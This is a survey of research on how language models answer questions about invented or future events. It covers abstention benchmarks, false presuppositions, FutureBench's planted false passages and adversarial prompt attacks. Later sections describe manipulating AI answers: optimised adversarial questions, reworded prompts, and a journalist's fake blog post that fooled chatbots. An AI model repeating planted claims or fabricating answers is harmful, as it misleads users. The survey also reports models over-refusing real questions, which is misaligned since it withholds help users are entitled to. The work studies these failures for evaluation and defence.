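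Testers need to choose the matching real events carefully. The 2018 final is a good match for the 2038 one because only the year differs. The invented Tromsø summit should be matched with a real summit of about the same size, because a model could pass by recognising the name of a famous climate conference. But a model may know nothing about a small real summit, in which case it should decline. This is likely to happen often, since according to *PhantomBench* (2026), models' responses to concepts that don't exist reliably predict their responses to rare real ones.

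The tester therefore has to confirm that the model knows each real event, and should do so with a question other than the test question. If the tester kept only the events for which the model had already answered the test question, this selection alone would ensure that the model never declined a real event.

### Grading the replies

If a model is asked who won a final that hasn't been played, "Brazil won 2–1" is a fabrication, and "That final hasn't been played yet" is correct. Tests differ on whether a reply such as "It hasn't been played yet, but Brazil would be a reasonable guess" counts as an abstention.

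*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge replies, and instructs it to count an approximate answer as an abstention if it comes with a disclaimer about the limits of the answering model's knowledge. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts "Most likely red" as an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which has questions about the physics of short videos, also counts a reply as an answer if the model hedges and then commits to a choice. The reply about Brazil would probably be an abstention in AbstentionBench and an answer in the other two.

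A separate grade for labelled forecasts avoids the problem, and denials of real events need their own grade too. A reply that the 2018 final never took place doesn't name a winner, but it is also false. AbstentionBench's judge counts a challenge to the question's premise as an abstention, so it would probably classify this reply as excessive caution.

Combining the grades into one number can hide what a model did. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about real people, works and businesses, and gave each reply up to three points, with one point for abstaining. Before the adjustment for difficulty, a model that abstained every time would earn a third of the available points. Separate counts, as in the table above, would show that it never answered.

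### AbstentionBench

A team at Meta released AbstentionBench in June 2025 and tested 20 models on it. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these questions have unknown answers or concern outdated information. Others rest on false premises, concern matters of opinion, or leave out something the model needs. Most of the datasets also contain answerable questions.

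The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample of replies. Its prompt included each dataset's label for whether a model should abstain, with a warning that the label might be wrong. Including the label could have biased some close decisions towards it.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models did better on questions with unknown answers than on the other kinds. Models abstained nearly perfectly on BIG-Bench's small set, which mixes future events with other unknowns such as unsolved problems. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of all questions with unknown answers and 53% of questions with a false premise.

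The 79% is only a rough guide to questions about the future, because it covers unsolved problems and requests that a text-only model can't fulfil as well as KUQ's future questions. "Who won the 2038 final?" also contains a false presupposition, so the 53% may be just as relevant.

Questions with unknown answers look harder in later results. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) applies AbstentionBench's labels to questions from KUQ and a fact-checking dataset. The models it covers, including GPT-4.1, were right about whether to abstain on only 64–72% of the questions with unknown answers, one of their two weakest categories. Much of the disagreement with the earlier results may come from using different questions. Like the earlier results, these don't separate questions about the future from others with unknown answers.

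Some of the benchmark's questions about outdated information come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers its maintainers keep up to date. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the versions from 28 October and 18 December 2024 and decided that a model should abstain on any question whose answer had changed. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95% of the questions about outdated information, but on only 74% of those in a smaller sample of the benchmark, so the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

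But a model whose training data ends before October cannot know which answers changed in those seven weeks. To get full marks on the changed questions, it would have to add a caveat to every fact that could have changed, and the judge would then count many of its good answers as needless abstentions. This may be why models that answered more FreshQA questions correctly tended to abstain less. These questions concern real changes that a model has missed, so they are a poor measure of how often it invents events.

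The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, made from Qwen 2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |

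Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B version, but it abstained on only two more of every hundred unanswerable questions.

Two of the models in the table, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill, are existing models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They got more answers right than the originals, but their abstention rates were 28 and 20 percentage points lower. Kirichenko and colleagues give the average of those two drops, 24%, as their headline result. When they let s1.1 reason for longer, it became more accurate on mathematics and science, but it abstained no more often and sometimes less. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

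The researchers' method may have contributed to the drop. After each reasoning model wrote out its reasoning, they added the words "Final Answer" before it replied, which could encourage it to give an answer. OpenAI's o1, which they ran through OpenAI's own service, abstained about as often as Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested Tülu 3, an open family of models, at successive stages of training. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention by only one or two points. Reasoning training can clearly reduce abstention, but results from two models from early 2025 can't show that it always does, or how much it affects abstention on questions about the future.

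Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question incorrect assumptions. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate. They doubt the prompt fixes the underlying weakness, because it doesn't improve a model's ability to reason about uncertainty.

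A model can abstain with high precision and still be too cautious. In a test with 90 unanswerable questions and 10 answerable ones, a model that always abstains has a precision of 90%. The share of answerable questions that a model declines doesn't depend in this way on the ratio of unanswerable to answerable questions.

The prompt would also need changes before anyone used it to test models on questions about events. It gives December 2023 as the date of the last knowledge update for every model, and it doesn't include today's date.

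### Old answers and muddled dates

A wrong answer about a recent event may simply be out of date. On 1 January 2025, Germany changed its tenancy law to let tenants object by email when they are given notice. Before then, they had to send a signed letter. If a model's answer to a tenant in February 2025 is that an email is invalid, that answer would have been correct two months earlier.

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built a test from changes like this. They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview compare the old and new versions of German statutes and write cases that depended on the difference. Legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 questions it wrote, across three types. They often rejected a question because the old and new rules led to the same result, so a model could have answered correctly without knowing about the change.

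For 115 of the accepted questions, the law had changed after 1 November 2024, later than the training cutoffs of the two models that Prior and colleagues tested. The models had no documents or web search, and their instructions included a fixed sentence to use if they didn't have enough information.

| Model | Correct legal outcome | Fully correct reasoning | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% (46 questions) | 0% | 0 |
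| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% (28 questions) | 0% | 22 |

Prior and colleagues report that in most cases the models confidently applied the old law. They point out that many questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful and unlawful, so a random guess would be right about half the time. A model that always applied the old law correctly would do much worse, because the experts had kept only questions where the old law gave a different result. ChatGPT-5.1's 40% therefore probably includes some correct outcomes reached for the wrong reasons.

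When the researchers supplied the statutes in force on the date of the case, the two models reached the correct outcome 83–87% of the time. Web search helped less, raising ChatGPT-5.1's score to 47% and Claude's to 63%.

The opposite mistake is to apply a new rule to an old case. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one was available. The order was unlawful then, but a change in the law that August made such orders lawful. Without documents or search, ChatGPT-5.2 gave the correct outcome on 50% of 113 such questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35%. A grader who checked only the current law would mark some right answers wrong.

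A grader can separate outdated answers from invented ones by checking whether the answer was true at some earlier date. This check would class the email rule as outdated and a named winner of the 2038 final as invented.

A model can also get the timing of a real event wrong even when it has the correct dates. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DROWZEE, a program that turns dated facts from Wikipedia into questions and works out the answers by logic. One question is whether the original *Ben 10* television series aired in the first to third year after 2000. Claude 3.5 correctly wrote that the series ran from 2005 to 2008, but then wrote that this fell within 2001 to 2003.

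Nine models gave hallucinated answers to between 16.7% (GPT-4) and 39.2% (Llama 2 70B) of DROWZEE's 1,800 questions about time. The researchers counted both false facts and faulty reasoning from correct facts as hallucinations, and faulty reasoning was more common for most of the models. Eight of the models did better on these questions than on DROWZEE's 7,200 other questions, while Llama 2 70B did worse.

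In a separate trial, the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a list of real wildfires and other disasters from 2023, mostly without dates, and asked whether the North African fires had come first. It answered yes because they were first on the list, so the only thing it made up was the order.

DROWZEE's rates therefore don't estimate how often models invent events. The program also counts a refusal as a normal response, so a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

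### Current models

The models in AbstentionBench and DROWZEE are now well out of date. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight much newer models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that allow abstention. These models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each question has an answerable version with the correct answer among the options and an unanswerable version with a wrong option in its place.

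When the correct answer was present, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36–49% and GPT-6 Astra on 63%. Removing the correct answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, about 5 on average. The increase was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct answer and 63% of the questions with one, so its separation is only about 0.11. Some of its abstentions on questions with a correct answer may have been right, because if the model didn't know the science, it had good reason to decline even when the correct answer was on the list.

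Questions about future events could give quite different results from Arctic questions, because the year 2038 is a clue that the wording of an Arctic question doesn't provide. The invented Tromsø summit also lacks such a clue, so it may be closer to the Arctic case.

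## Questions that take an invented event for granted

The testers made some of the Arctic questions unanswerable by taking the right answer off the list. "What did the 2017 Tromsø Summit on Desert Farming decide?" has no right answer because there was no summit. A direct answer would name a decision, such as "It decided to fund more wells." A question presupposes a statement if its direct answers can be true only if that statement is true. If the statement is false, the question has a false presupposition, so all its direct answers are false.

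"Did the summit take place?" does not presuppose that the summit happened, so it has a true direct answer, "no". The words "the summit" may still suggest that somebody planned one, which "Was there a summit?" does not. "What did the summit decide?" presupposes that the summit met and that it reached a decision. If a real summit ended without a decision, the question would still have a false presupposition, but the right reply would be different.

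Yes-or-no questions can contain false presuppositions too. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of direct and loaded political questions, gives an example in German about whether Anna has skipped school again. Both "yes" and "no" imply that she has skipped school before. Likewise, either answer to "Did the Tromsø summit meet again in 2019?" implies that it met earlier.

People usually go along with such assumptions. If a colleague mentions that her sister is visiting, people accept that she has a sister without asking for proof. Linguists call this accommodation, and it is normally sensible because most of what people take for granted is true. A model trained on human writing has probably seen far more replies that supply the requested detail than replies that reject the question. To answer correctly when a user asks what the summit decided, the model has to check whether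 the summit took place, which the user didn't ask, and then give a different kind of reply from the one the user wanted. If the user asks "Did the summit take place?", the model only has to check what the user asked.

Checking a question for false assumptions before answering it can be hard for a model. *Syn-QA2* (2024) reports that models had more trouble telling whether a question contained a false assumption than answering such questions. This may be because the task puts one question inside another. The models did worse at this task when the questions were about obscure subjects, which would include a small summit.

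### What a model can reply

A model can respond to a question about the summit's decision in at least four ways. The examples are invented.

| Type of reply | Example | Does it accept that the summit met? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "I don't know of a summit by that name. Is the name right?" | No |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure of the details, but it probably backed drip irrigation." | Yes |
| Comply | "It backed drip irrigation." | Yes |
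| Elaborate | "It backed drip irrigation in a declaration signed by 31 countries, over Chile's objections." | Yes, and it adds more false details |

The hedge expresses doubt only about the decision, so it sounds careful while still implying that the summit took place. Even "I don't know what it decided" lets the user go on believing that there was a summit. That reply counts as an abstention because it invents nothing, but it isn't very helpful.

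A simple grading scheme may not distinguish all these replies. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a language model judge to score a reply 1 if it challenges the false presupposition, even implicitly, and 0 if it treats the presupposition as true. The hedge, the short answer and the elaborate answer would presumably all score 0, although the elaborate one gives the user more false information to repeat. "I don't know what it decided" doesn't clearly fit either grade.

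### Old myths and new inventions

Few tests of false presuppositions use dated events, so much of the evidence applies to invented events only by analogy. FreshQA, an early test, includes some questions with false premises. *FreshLLMs* (2023) reports results on it, without web search, for models with between 770 million and 540 billion parameters, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Models of every size struggled with questions that needed recent information, which they didn't have, and with questions that had false premises. Missing information explains the second problem less well, because a false premise can be about something that happened long before the training data ends.

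Those models are now very old. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2024) covers another early group, InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot. Their responses agreed with 23–32% of false health claims already in circulation, and with 49–55% of claims the researchers had made up. One likely reason is that people have already debunked many of the older claims, so the training data contains corrections. Nobody has written a correction for a newly invented claim or an invented summit.

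The researchers also varied how strongly each question took its claim for granted. With more presumptuous wording, every model except Bing Copilot agreed with the claim considerably more often, whether it was true or false. This suggests that the models were responding to the user's confidence as well as to the facts. Bing Copilot may have been the exception because it could search the web.

Newer models still have this weakness. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, asked questions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than models without reasoning, but they failed to challenge 26–42% of the false presuppositions, and the strength of the wording still affected their answers. In AbstentionBench, by contrast, reasoning training lowered abstention. Reasoning may make a model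 more likely to notice a claim it knows to be false, but no more willing to admit that it doesn't know something, which is what the question about the Tromsø summit requires.

A model can also reject presuppositions that are true. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses four benchmarks to test several methods for catching false presuppositions. Better performance on questions with false presuppositions consistently came with worse performance on questions with true ones, because the fact-checking step often rejected presuppositions it could not verify. Qwen3 32B made the same mistake when it denied that copper horse armor exists in Minecraft.

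Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common false presuppositions are. If a share f of all questions contains one, a method improves overall accuracy only if

f × (gain on false presuppositions) > (1 − f) × (loss on true ones).

Suppose a method gains 30 percentage points on questions with false presuppositions and loses 5 points on the rest. It helps overall only if more than 5/35, or about 14%, of the questions have false presuppositions. The experiments showed a net loss with a realistic mix of questions.

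### Invented names

The large test closest to questions about the Tromsø summit is *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It tested 13 models with requests to describe things that don't exist, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" One part of the test used 8,000 invented names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The other used 1,950 invented names of businesses, events and products, created with the help of three language models. The team searched the web for these names to make sure that none turned up.

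A reply counted as a false acceptance if it treated the invented thing as real. Llama 3.1 70B graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human graders on about 95% of a sample of 440. A separate part of the study used 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia to measure how often the models declined to answer questions about real things.

The last column shows the separation measure from the tests of abstention, which is the share of invented names declined minus the share of real questions declined. It is calculated from the published rates for businesses, events and products.

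| Model | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Accepted invented species and medicines | Declined real questions | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 11% | 57% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 20% | 83% | 0.10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 60% | 57% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 67% | 20% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 66% | 4% | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 95% | 8% | 0.14 |

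Of the 13 models, Llama 3.1 405B accepted the fewest invented businesses, events and products, but it also declined more than half the questions about real things. GPT-4o accepted about eight times as many invented things, yet it was much better at telling invented from real. Llama 3.1 8B seems cautious, but it declined 83% of the questions about real things. The comparison is rough because the questions about real things were about details on Wikipedia pages, while the prompts about invented things were requests to describe a whole business or event.

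Most models were much worse at spotting invented species. A made-up Latin name built from genuine parts looks like thousands of real names that hardly anyone has written about, so the model has little basis for rejecting it. Invented small conferences may be hard to spot for the same reason.

Events made up 300 of every 650 names in the group with businesses and products. The published rates pool all three, but they still put limits on the rate for events. Llama 3.1 405B accepted at most 5% of the events and GPT-4o at most 41%, the rates they would have if every name they accepted were an event. Mistral 7B accepted so many names that, even if it accepted every business and product, it must also have accepted at least 52% of the events.

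Bang and colleagues had the event names generated from a type of event and a place, without a date. The events were therefore not set in the future, and the results apply more to invented past events than to the 2038 World Cup final. For invented businesses and events, false acceptance was highest in places that books mention moderately often, and lower in both famous and obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model may have learned enough about a famous city to detect that something is missing, and may detect that it has learned little about an obscure one, but is less certain how much it has learned about places in between.

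### Invented details in medical cases

A false presupposition can also appear among plausible details. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Physicians checked the cases. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

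They tested six models under three conditions, which produced 5,400 responses.

| Result | Normal settings | With a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |

Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Omar and colleagues describe this as the range across models and prompting methods, but it can't include results with the warning, because GPT-4o's rate fell to 23% with it. Shorter descriptions were slightly more likely to lead to a hallucination than longer ones with the same medical content.

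According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average error rate fell by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half, though Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in the same piece that the warning cut errors nearly in half. The warning was useful but far from sufficient, since 44% of responses still elaborated on a fiction. Every case contained a fabrication, so these rates can't show whether the warning also made the models doubt real tests and symptoms.

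In the third condition, the researchers set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. This change brought no significant improvement, though it should have helped if the models had been making things up because of unlucky random choices. The result suggests that elaborating on the false detail was often the most probable response.

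None of these details was an event, and a clinical description differs from a question about a summit. A model has only the user's account of what a particular patient's blood test showed, so it has to rely on that account, and it may also accept the name of the test as real. A user who writes "I spoke at the Tromsø summit and need a summary of its decisions" encourages the same kind of reliance. The medical results support the general point that one invented name in an otherwise ordinary request can lead a model to elaborate, and that a warning helps, but the rates don't carry over to questions about events.

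Klang later worked on a study that tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation. He says in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that, for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct.

### Wording designed to cause errors

An attacker can word a question to make a model hallucinate. *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) compares hallucinations to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Researchers first studied these in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program misidentify it.

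Yao and colleagues started with common-sense questions that a model answered correctly. They then altered each question until the model gave a false answer they had chosen beforehand. Some of the altered questions were still partly readable, while others were strings of nonsense.

| Model | Success with altered questions | Success with nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 92% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 54% | 31% |

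The exact percentages are all consistent with a test of only 26 questions, which is too few for a precise estimate. Both models are also long obsolete. One of Vicuna's answers concerns a dated event. The original question was when the Second World War began. After the question was altered, Vicuna replied that it began on 1 September 2022, when the United States declared war on the "Islamic Caliphate".

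The researchers argue that such failures are a basic feature of transformers. They prove that someone who can freely change the numbers representing the input can make an attention block produce any output. The proof makes every position in the input identical to the desired one, so that averaging them gives the desired output. This shows how much control an attacker could have in principle, but it doesn't explain why a model invents a World Cup winner when asked a plain question that nobody has optimised to mislead it.

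Yao and colleagues also tested a defence based on the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. They measured this by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each possible first token. If one token has a probability of 90% and two others have 5% each, the entropy is about 0.39 with natural logarithms. If five tokens are equally likely, it is about 1.61. The model refuses to answer when the entropy is above a set threshold.

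At a threshold of 1.6, Vicuna still answered all the original questions. It refused 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the nonsense prompts, so many attacks got through. The defence may be even less useful for non-events. A reply about the 2038 final could begin with "The" whether it then rejects the question or names a winner, so the relevant uncertainty might appear only several tokens later.

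More natural wording can also increase errors. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) used a language model to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The new versions were harder to read, less formal and less concrete. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more factual errors.

The team used the questions to test five strategies for improving accuracy, three of which work on commercial models. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model check one another's answers. HonestLLM has the model analyse any confusing or unanswerable parts of a question before it answers. FreshPrompt, from the researchers behind FreshQA, adds search results to the prompt.

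| Strategy | GPT-4o, original → reworded | Gemini 2.0 Flash, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 → 4.78 | 2.45 → 4.13 |
| Multi-agent debate | 2.83 → 4.46 | 2.47 → 3.38 |
| HonestLLM | 1.84 → 3.36 | 2.16 → 3.31 |
| FreshPrompt | 2.92 → 4.80 | 2.00 → 3.40 |

(The paper's description of the experiment names GPT-4o mini, but its results name GPT-4o.)

Rewording the questions raised the error score in every case. Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategies fail against rewording, which is a little harsh because HonestLLM lowered GPT-4o's score on the reworded questions from 4.78 to 3.36, not far above its unaided score on the original questions. Search results helped Gemini but not GPT-4o. The other two strategies require access to a model's internals, so the team tested them on open models. Editing Vicuna 1.5's internal representations lowered its score on the reworded questions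 from 5.52 to 4.88, but steering it away from the answers of a deliberately less accurate copy raised the score to 5.86.

Some of the increase may come from rewording that changed the questions' meaning. The reworded questions averaged 0.66 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where identical questions score 1.00 and random pairs score 0.07. Bang and colleagues also found that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers were inaccurate or outdated, such as one about cannabis laws in Asia.

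A filter for unnatural text blocked all the prompts made with the method from *LLM Lies* but let all the reworded questions through. Neither study tested invented events, though. TruthfulQA includes some questions with false presuppositions, such as one that assumes Californian visionaries got all their ideas from taking something. Wang and colleagues don't report results for those questions separately, so it is unclear whether vague or convoluted wording makes a model more likely to accept an event that never happened.

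### How testers write these questions

Developers can check for this weakness with ordinary-sounding questions. Red-teaming tools, which look for failures before users run into them, can generate these questions automatically. Promptfoo's *Hallucination Plugin* describes a tool that writes requests for specific information very unlikely to be known or verifiable. Examples include the daily routine of Julius Caesar's personal chef and the top five authentic Namibian restaurants in Savannah, Georgia.

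These examples test slightly different things. Caesar may well have had a cook, but a model would have to invent the details of the cook's routine because no record of it is likely to survive. The restaurant request presupposes that there are at least five such restaurants, which someone could check. A tester measuring responses to non-events would need to separate these cases, since "there was no such chef" would be a poor reply to the first, but "there aren't five" might be a good reply to the second.

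Promptfoo also lists several grounds for criticising a reply, including fabricated details, overconfidence, irrelevant information and self-contradiction. A single failure rate based on all of them would not show how often a model made something up. The tool is better suited to finding bad replies for a person to read than to estimating how common they are.

In one published example from the University of Hong Kong business school's hallucination test, the user complains about using an iPhone in 2000, seven years before Apple sold the first one, and asks for other recommendations. In the sample bad reply, the model agrees that the phone was not very good and suggests an "iPhone 2" from 2001, an "iPhone 3" from 2003 and an "iPhone Nano" from 2005. The reference answer is that there was no iPhone in 2000.

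The user's statement contains the false claim, but the request for recommendations doesn't strictly depend on it, so a model could suggest a good current phone without writing anything false. That reply would help someone who had mistyped the year, but it would leave the error uncorrected and wouldn't match the reference answer.

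## False reports in documents and search results

The false claim can also come from a document that the model reads. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI reported that the American president, who was alive, had died of rabies (Tom's Guide, *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*). *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, traces the report to internet users who had fed the system false information as a joke.

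A BBC journalist wrote a blog post about an event he had made up, the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, and ranked himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. The post fooled ChatGPT and Gemini within a day. Some replies noted that the post might be a joke, and Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled, according to his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, reprinted in Namibian Sun. Google then changed its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but similar tricks still worked, according to 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*.

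A planted passage, like that blog post, is a document containing a false claim that someone has put where a model will read it. If the model repeats the claim as its answer, this is false adoption. It isn't strictly a hallucination, because a document supports the answer.

### When the passage is the only evidence

If a user asks who won last week's election, the model's training data won't include the result, so it should answer from the news it finds, as a person with a single newspaper would. If the news is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, but relying on it was reasonable.

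The case is different when the model already has an answer. Suppose its memory and a document disagree, and exactly one of them is right. Let m be the chance that the model's memory is right on this kind of question, and d the chance that this kind of document is right, each judged separately. If their errors are independent, the chance that the document is the right one is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)].

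For an old and famous event, m might be 0.95. With d at 0.9, the document is right only 32% of the time, so the model should keep its own answer. For an event after the training data ends, m might be 0.1, and the document is then right 99% of the time. But if someone has filled the search results with false pages and d is only 0.05, the figure falls back to 32%. (All these values are invented.)

No single rule works in all three cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes this argument about existing methods, which decide whether to trust the document or the model's memory before seeing the question. A disagreement between the two doesn't show which one is wrong, so the paper's method also estimates how reliable the documents are.

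A model can also report what a source says without accepting or rejecting the claim. "One blog names a winner, but I found no other report of the contest" is true even if the contest never took place, and it shows the user how thin the evidence is. "The winner was a BBC journalist" leaves that out. A test that accepts only a bare answer can't show whether the model would otherwise have named its source.

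### FutureBench

*FutureBench*, which Yi-Cheng Lai and Hen-Hsen Huang of Academia Sinica in Taipei released in November 2026, is a test of this kind. It contains 3,629 English questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length. One supports the correct answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one doesn't contain the answer. One question asks whom Joe Biden nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage names Julian Castro.

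Lai and Huang tested five models on the 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before those models' stated cutoffs. The other 1,802 questions concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. Without a passage, the models answered 1.3–10.0% of these later questions correctly. Even those correct answers may not reflect knowledge of recent news, since a question linked to a 2026 event may ask about an older fact, such as the office a Virginia politician held from 2018 to 2022.

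In the main comparison, a "Baseline" prompt warned the model that the passage might be wrong and told it to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. A "Verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer mainly from the passage or abstain. Each arrow in the table runs from Baseline to Verify.

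| Model | False answers adopted, events before cutoff | False answers adopted, events after cutoff | Correct with a true passage, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
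| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

With the Baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about events before its cutoff and 92.0% of those about events after it. The most likely reason is that it less often had its own answer to compare with the passage. For events before the cutoff, it adopted 33.1% of the false answers when it had answered correctly without a passage, and 76.4% when it hadn't. Across all six models, the adoption rate for events after the cutoff ranged from 71.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 94.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1, the newest of the six, was a year old when the study appeared.

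GPT-5.1 also answered 86.9% of the later questions correctly from true passages. Taken with the 92%, this means it was answering from nearly any passage that supplied an answer. Every prompt told the models to output only the final answer, so they could not write "according to this passage" or add a warning. Their only safe option was to abstain with a fixed phrase.

Oddly, GPT-5.1 accepted false passages slightly more often than true ones. With the Verify prompt, all six models did so on the later events. They could hardly have known the answers, so the cause is probably in the materials. The false passages may state their answers more plainly, or the planted answers may be easier for the grader to match. Gemini 3 Flash was both the writer and the grader. Nobody checked its grades by hand, though GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of them in a sample of 200.

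The models also guessed when they had a document to read. When the passage on a later event lacked the answer, Claude abstained 80.9% of the time, but GPT-4.1 mini only 27.0%. GPT-4.1 mini knew fewer than 5% of these answers unaided, so most of its other replies were probably guesses.

### Why checking can make things worse

A model can check whether a passage is relevant, complete and internally consistent. A well-written false report passes all three checks. To detect that the report is false, the model needs other information to compare it with, and it usually lacks that information for a recent event.

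The Verify prompt also gives the passage priority over the model's own knowledge. To study this separately, Lai and Huang wrote a "Passage-first" prompt that gives the passage priority but doesn't ask for a check. They compared the prompts on 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026.

Llama 4 Maverick's adoption rate for false answers rose from 90.7% with Baseline to 96.7% with Passage-first, then fell to 79.2% with Verify. For o4-mini, the rates were 82.3%, 97.3% and 95.6%. Giving the passage priority therefore raised the rate by 15 points for o4-mini but only 6 for Llama, which had less room to rise. The request to check then lowered Llama's rate by 17.5 points, to below its Baseline level, but o4-mini's by less than 2.

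This describes the difference between the models but doesn't explain why o4-mini so rarely rejected a passage after checking it. The comparison is also imperfect, because Passage-first allowed a model to use its own knowledge if the passage was insufficient, whereas Verify instructed it to abstain.

Lai and Huang tried several other prompts on o4-mini with the same questions and false passages.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | False answers adopted by o4-mini |
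|---|---|---|
| Soft | Weigh both sources, preferring your own knowledge if the passage seems wrong | 69.0% |
| Adversarial-Aware | The passage may be deliberately misleading, so put your own knowledge first | 75.2% |
| Baseline | Use both sources and give the answer you believe | 82.3% |
| Knowledge-Anchor | Decide on an answer from your own knowledge, then compare it with the passage | 84.1% |
| Brief | Check the passage, and use your own knowledge if it is unreliable | 89.5% |
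| CoT-Extended | Assess the passage in steps, then choose a source or abstain | 93.0% |
| Verify | Check the passage, then answer mainly from it or abstain | 95.6% |
| Context only | Ignore your own knowledge | 96.6% |
| Passage-first | Prefer the passage when the two conflict | 97.3% |

The CoT-Extended prompt left o4-mini free to choose its own knowledge, yet adoption was almost 11 points higher than with Baseline. Passage priority may therefore not be the only cause. The model may also treat a false passage as safe to use once it has passed a check for relevance and consistency. The Soft prompt had the lowest adoption rate, but Lai and Huang didn't test it with true passages, so the prompt may have made o4-mini reject those too.

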